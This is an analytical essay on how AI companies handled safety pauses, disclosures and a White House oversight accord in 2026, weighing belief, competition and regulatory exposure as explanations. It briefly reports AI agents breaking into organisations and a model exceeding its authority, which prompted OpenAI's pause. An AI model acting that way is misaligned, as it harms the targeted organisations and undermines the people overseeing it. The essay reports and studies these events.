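The companies' disclosures differed more than the incidents did. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Google disclosed its incident four months after it happened, and only when a newspaper asked. Differences in the companies' beliefs would predict this, but so would differences in regulatory exposure, because Google had much more reason to fear another investigation. Anthropic's record also weakens its argument against pausing unilaterally, which depends on its being much safer than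 its rivals, because its models had broken into as many organisations as Google's.

OpenAI made the largest sacrifice that autumn. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. It then halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause came at "real competitive cost".

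Competitive position did not predict the pause, because OpenAI was in a close race with Anthropic and fell behind by pausing. Regulatory exposure explains it well, since releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend in court after one set of agents had attacked another company. Belief may also have mattered, since employees raised the alarm and the company listened. The episode is not enough to separate these two explanations, but it shows that a company without a strict pause commitment may still pause after a sufficiently embarrassing accident.

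On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace, and cooperating with China on safety. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first of these. A few days later, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

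Zuckerberg's answer is useful evidence because a company somewhat behind has much to gain if the leaders slow down, as Musk did when he supported a pause in 2023. Low concern about catastrophe explains why Meta turned down that advantage better than its competitive position does, though Meta may also have worried that a slowdown would restrict it just as it was trying to catch up.

### The White House accord

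Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee everything. None of the layers requires a company to stop training or releasing a model. The accord has no legal force, but it leaves open making its measures law later.

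Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Trump AI accord. Zuckerberg proposed it and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. He had discussed it with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to gather support. The accord sets no penalties or timetable.

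Meta's drafting of the accord is the clearest case in the record where regulatory exposure explains what a company did. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts that an industry will offer voluntary safeguards when public anger makes a law more likely, and that it will want all its members to take part. Meta had very high exposure, little sign of a safety mission and $65 million committed to state politics, so belief in safety can't explain why it took the lead. The accord goes further than Meta's 2025 framework, which mentioned no internal audit or board committee. But an independent committee has limited power over a chief executive who holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

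Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but Microsoft didn't sign. The signalling explanation fails here too. If companies make safety promises to reassure business customers, Microsoft should have been among the first to sign, particularly as it already audited its framework internally.

### Slowing down in November

Anthropic's new policy faced its hardest test two months later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. Amodei said that delays in launching models had been "costly" and that no particular incident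 had prompted the new delay.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Reassigning staff is better evidence of sincerity than the delay, because people working on something else can't improve the next model.

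Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, a gain of roughly $90 billion on a valuation of about $1.3 trillion. Investors may have decided that a careful company was worth more, or that an accident would cost more than six weeks of training. They may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, so it could not affect the $81 billion the company had already raised.

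Anthropic was also under pressure from people who had once supported it. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. According to Amodei, a reputation for responsibility helps the company recruit, and rivals start copying a practice once candidates give it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. The delay may therefore have protected a commercially valuable reputation. The revised policy also calls for a company with a clear lead to delay, though Anthropic did not claim to have reached the policy's threshold for highly capable models.

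Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people and to prove their safeguards sufficient before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals. Anthropic had given the same collective action problem as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

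OpenAI proposed measuring the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of $N$ words or word fragments,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. The result depends on the text and on how each developer divides it into fragments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

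The two companies disagreed about who should enforce the limits. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains, OpenAI's essay relied on agreement among laboratories, gave governments no specific role and did not say who would check compliance. Amodei wanted public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and have the power to block their training or release. OpenAI wasn't rejecting all regulation, since it had called for national safety rules in September, but its November plan would leave much more control with the companies.

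When a company refuses to pause alone, its support for a law that binds every developer was supposed to show whether it refuses on principle or is using its rivals as an excuse. By that standard, Anthropic's November proposal is good evidence of principle. It is stronger than the draft bill the company circulated in October, and it would let officials stop the leading developer's next model. But a leader could still gain if the same rules held back its closest competitors.

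Anthropic says it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. For highly capable models, Anthropic promises in its policy to delay only while it has a clear lead or, if its competitors all have strong safeguards, until its own match theirs. An extension that let a less careful rival overtake it would go beyond both promises and would be hard to explain by competitive position.
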